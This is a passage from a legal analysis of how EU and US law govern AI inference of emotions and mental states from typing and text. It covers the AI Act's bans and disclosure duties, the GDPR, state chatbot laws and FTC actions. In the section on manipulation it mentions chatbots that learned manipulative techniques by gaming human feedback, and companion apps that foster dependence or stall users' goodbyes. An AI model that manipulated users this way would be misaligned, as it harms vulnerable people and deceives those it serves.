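The ban doesn't cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software may warn a driver who is getting tired. Stress is harder to classify. The guidelines rule out general monitoring of stress at work and software that detects burnout or depression in staff. An EU employer that used typing data to monitor stress, as researchers did in the Swiss and Finnish offices, would therefore take a serious legal risk. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt.

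*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, criticizes the thin line between emotions and states such as pain or fatigue, which can look like emotions. It also notes that the guidelines don't distinguish emotion from mood. A vendor could therefore sell a stress detector as a fatigue detector. The Commission already warns that calling anger an "attitude" doesn't avoid the ban.

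Mental effort and expertise are probably not emotions, so the ban would not cover ExPerT, which uses typing to estimate how much someone knows. However, ExPerT could count as high-risk under the Act if a school used it to evaluate what students had learned.

Both exceptions are narrow. A medical use requires an approved medical device, and improving general well-being doesn't count. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may measure anxiety in someone who handles dangerous chemicals if stress creates a specific danger, but may not use the results to judge that person's work. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results don't reach human resources or affect the person's job.

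Customers don't have this protection. A call centre may track its callers' anger to help employees respond, but not the employees' own anger. The guidelines say this ban also doesn't cover software that infers customers' emotions from keystrokes to personalize adverts, although other parts of the Act do.

### Disclosure and the high-risk category

Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it, clearly and no later than their first interaction with it. Systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes are exempt. A shop whose chatbot estimates customers' moods from their typing rhythm would therefore have to tell them before or as they start typing. This duty doesn't apply if the chatbot relies only on their words, although customers must still be told they are talking to an AI if this isn't obvious.

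The duty requires the operator to disclose that the system is operating, but not what it has inferred about a particular person. In July 2026, the European Commission published separate guidance on the duty, titled *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its summary of the guidance that emotion recognition systems are also high-risk unless the Act bans them.

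Providers may sell high-risk systems, but they must manage risks, document how each system works, provide for human oversight, state the system's accuracy in its instructions and register it in an EU database. The accuracy requirement could be particularly useful for typing software, because its published scores have often depended on favourable tests.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies need. They had published only one of these standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's updated guide to the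 timetable, *AI Act* (2025).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to disclose emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

In December 2026, a shop can therefore estimate customers' moods from their typing rhythm if it tells them and complies with other laws. The system's supplier doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements for another year. The amendments didn't change the wording of the three bans in the table, but they added bans on AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These took effect on 2 December 2026.

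### Manipulation that causes significant harm

The ban on manipulation applies to all AI systems, whatever data they use, so it can cover a chatbot that only reads text. According to the European Commission, an authority has to establish four things:

- A company sold the system, put it into service or used it.
- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques were meant to distort people's behaviour or had that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to one they would not otherwise have made.
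- The resulting behaviour caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The company doesn't have to intend any of this. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, as the model trained on simulated users' ratings did. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. This gives developers a reason to test whether their chatbots treat distressed users differently.

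Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group a system targets, so they could overlook a chatbot that harms only 2% of its users. But the guidelines allow them to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether smaller effects add up. A chatbot that persuaded users to gamble their rent money would be a strong candidate for the ban. One that once delayed a goodbye by hinting that it had one more thing to say would not. If it did so every night to a teenager who then stopped sleeping properly, the cumulative harm might be significant.

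The guidelines make a similar distinction for companion chatbots. An app that makes users emotionally dependent and is likely to contribute to suicidal behaviour can fall under the ban. An app that uses estimates of users' emotions to be more appealing, and gets people to use it more, is allowed if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Most engagement optimization is probably allowed, or at least it would be hard to prove that it falls under the ban.

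Persuasion that adapts to a person's mental state raises the same problem. The guidelines give an example of manipulation in which a company secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. But if each customer overpays by €10, an authority may struggle to show significant harm, even if the company makes millions.

### Which vulnerabilities count

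A second ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it applies only if the AI materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. But it doesn't require proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because lawmakers assumed that these groups are less able to protect themselves.

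This list leaves out most of the states in which chatbot users might be easiest to exploit. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so chronic depression could qualify, but a single evening of low mood would not. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count as economic situations. The nurse who asked a chatbot about extra shifts might therefore be protected because of her debts, but not because she was exhausted after her divorce.

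Exploiting a passing state can still fall under the first ban, where the guidelines place cases of loneliness. The authority would then have to prove that the chatbot used a manipulative technique and impaired the person's decision. In practice, the law protects people less from exploitation of a passing state than from exploitation of a lasting characteristic.

### Health data that nobody disclosed

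The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines "biometric data" more narrowly than the AI Act does, as only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Typing rhythm that a company uses only to estimate mood may therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

The GDPR gives special protection to information about health, including mental health. If a program estimates that a user is probably depressed, the operator generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception, whether the estimate came from the timing of keystrokes or from the text itself. Under the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition, by contrast, the source of the estimate is decisive.

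The Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner counts as disclosing sensitive information because it could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. In 2024 it held that an order for medicine from an online pharmacy is health data about the customer, even if the medicine might be for someone else.

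Together, these rulings make it hard for an operator to argue that an estimate is not health data because it is only a guess. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the operator would probably be processing health data about all 230 people flagged as depressed, including the 190 who were not depressed.

It is less clear whether estimates of everyday emotions count as health data. A note that a customer is annoyed probably reveals nothing about their health, but "probable depressive episode" is certainly a claim about it. "Low mood" could count or not, perhaps depending on whether the operator keeps it for a minute or tracks it for a year. Even when an estimate isn't health data, the operator needs a legal basis for processing it and has to inform the user. An employer can seldom rely on consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse.

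Strict rules on health data can also make it harder to help people. The GDPR allows a company to process health data without consent to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A user who types about suicide can usually consent, so the exception usually doesn't apply. When Facebook expanded its software for finding suicidal posts in 2017, it left out the EU, apparently because of privacy rules. An opt-in feature such as Trusted Contact is easier to justify.

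Data protection authorities have fined companies for related practices. In 2022 Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back, and had not properly told callers about the analysis. In 2025 Italy's authority fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly because it had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks. The Hungarian case involved voices and the Italian one wasn't specifically about inferring emotions, so neither establishes how the law applies to a chatbot that estimates mood from text.

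### American laws that name keystrokes

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, lists "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as biometric information if they contain identifying information. DeepSeek and TikTok may have taken the similar phrase in their privacy policies from this law, since companies often copy a law's categories. The definition covers information that a company uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity, so a program that measured typing rhythm only to estimate sadness might fall outside it.

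But the same law treats some inferences as personal information, including those a company draws to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends", attitudes or behaviour. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see inferences a company has generated about them, even if the company worked them out internally. A stored profile of a user's moods could therefore be subject to the law even if it came entirely from the text of their messages.

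California also protects neural data, but only if it comes from measuring the nervous system, not if a company infers it from other information. A chat history that reveals anxiety would therefore not qualify, even though a brain recording that reveals the same anxiety would. Ienca and Farahany worry about this gap.

Washington's My Health My Data Act also lists keystroke patterns, again only if they contain identifying information. But it goes further, because its definition of consumer health data includes mental health information that a company infers from non-health data, and it expressly covers inferences made by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect consumer health data unless the collection is necessary for a service the person requested, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. People can also sue under the state's consumer protection law. If a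 chatbot inferred depression from a user's recipe requests in order to choose an advert, it would be hard to argue that the inference was necessary for the service the user requested.

Illinois's biometric privacy law, which has led to many lawsuits, covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of eyes, hands and faces, but not typing. A 2025 Illinois law restricts AI in therapy and forbids licensed professionals from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. That ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover what clients write as well as their typing rhythm, though only in therapy.

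### Laws that require chatbots to detect distress

New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, so their software must infer something about users. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring them to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

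California's law, in force since January 2026, similarly requires operators to refer users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

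Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for detection. An operator could meet its reporting duty by reporting many referrals that were mostly false alarms, or only a few because it missed most of the people in crisis. The referral count would be more informative if operators also had to estimate how many cases they missed.

These laws also do little to limit engagement optimization for adults. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill. The final law doesn't forbid a chatbot to object when an adult says goodbye.

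Utah has dealt more directly with exploiting what people disclose. Under a 2025 law, a company that offers a mental health chatbot may not use what someone types to decide whether to show them an advert, which product to advertise or how to present it. The law exempts adverts for the chatbot itself. Because it bans these uses of the input, it applies whether or not the company inferred a mental state. However, it covers only mental health chatbots, and many people confide in general-purpose ones.

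### The FTC and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices without a specific law on chatbots. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online therapy company, to pay $7.8 million. The FTC had alleged that BetterHelp promised to keep customers' health information private, then shared it with Facebook and other companies for advertising. It also alleged that a customer's email address alone could reveal that they had sought therapy. If a chatbot company broke a promise not to use estimates of users' distress for advertising, the FTC could make a similar argument.

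In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, test for harm to children and use or share what people say in conversations. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. It can publish a report based on the study, but it would have to bring a separate case to penalize a company.

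Lawsuits over text that people type but never send usually rely on older wiretapping laws. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a man filled in an online insurance form while another company's software recorded his entries in real time. He was asked to accept the privacy policy only at the end. A federal appeals court held that California's wiretap law requires consent before the recording starts.

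A 2025 decision by the same court made such lawsuits harder to bring. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, a woman complained that Microsoft's session-replay software had recorded her visit to a pet supply website. The court held that she could not sue in federal court because she hadn't shown a concrete harm, such as the exposure of embarrassing or private information. Someone whose abandoned message described a suicide attempt would have a stronger argument than she did.

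Wiretap laws mainly target outsiders who listen to a conversation. A company that runs its own chatbot can argue that it is one of the parties, so it can't be eavesdropping. That argument is less convincing for a draft the user decided not to send, and weaker still if the company passes the draft to an outside vendor. Even a successful wiretap lawsuit would concern the recording, not the inference the company drew from it.

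### Does text fall through the gap?

One view is that the law has a serious gap, because text reveals the most about people's feelings but escapes the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition. The opposing view is that other laws already cover harmful uses. The Commission notes that emotion recognition outside the Act's ban may still break the rules on manipulation, consumer protection or data protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act allows may be unlawful under the GDPR.

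European consumer law supports the second view. Its rules on unfair commercial practices do not require significant harm. They also class a practice as aggressive if a trader exploits a misfortune or circumstance that it knows is serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This could cover a chatbot that sells an expensive subscription to someone who has just described a bereavement. A stored estimate of "acute grief" might help to prove that the company knew about the person's condition.

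If the model has only learned to sell harder after certain phrases, there may be no such estimate, and the company can say it knew nothing about the customer's grief. Consumer law also covers only commercial practices, so it would not clearly apply to a manager who uses text to find out which employees are unhappy, though the GDPR would. From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will also cover software that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, even if it uses only text.

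The exemption for text may not be permanent. The workplace ban refers to AI systems that "infer emotions" and, unlike the definition of an "emotion recognition system", doesn't mention biometric data. The European Commission limits the ban to biometric data to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act. It also argues for reading the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. An employee could reply that lawmakers chose not to use the defined term in the ban, and that the imbalance of power at work is the same whatever data the employer analyses. If the Court of Justice agreed, the second version of the employer's chatbot would be illegal too.
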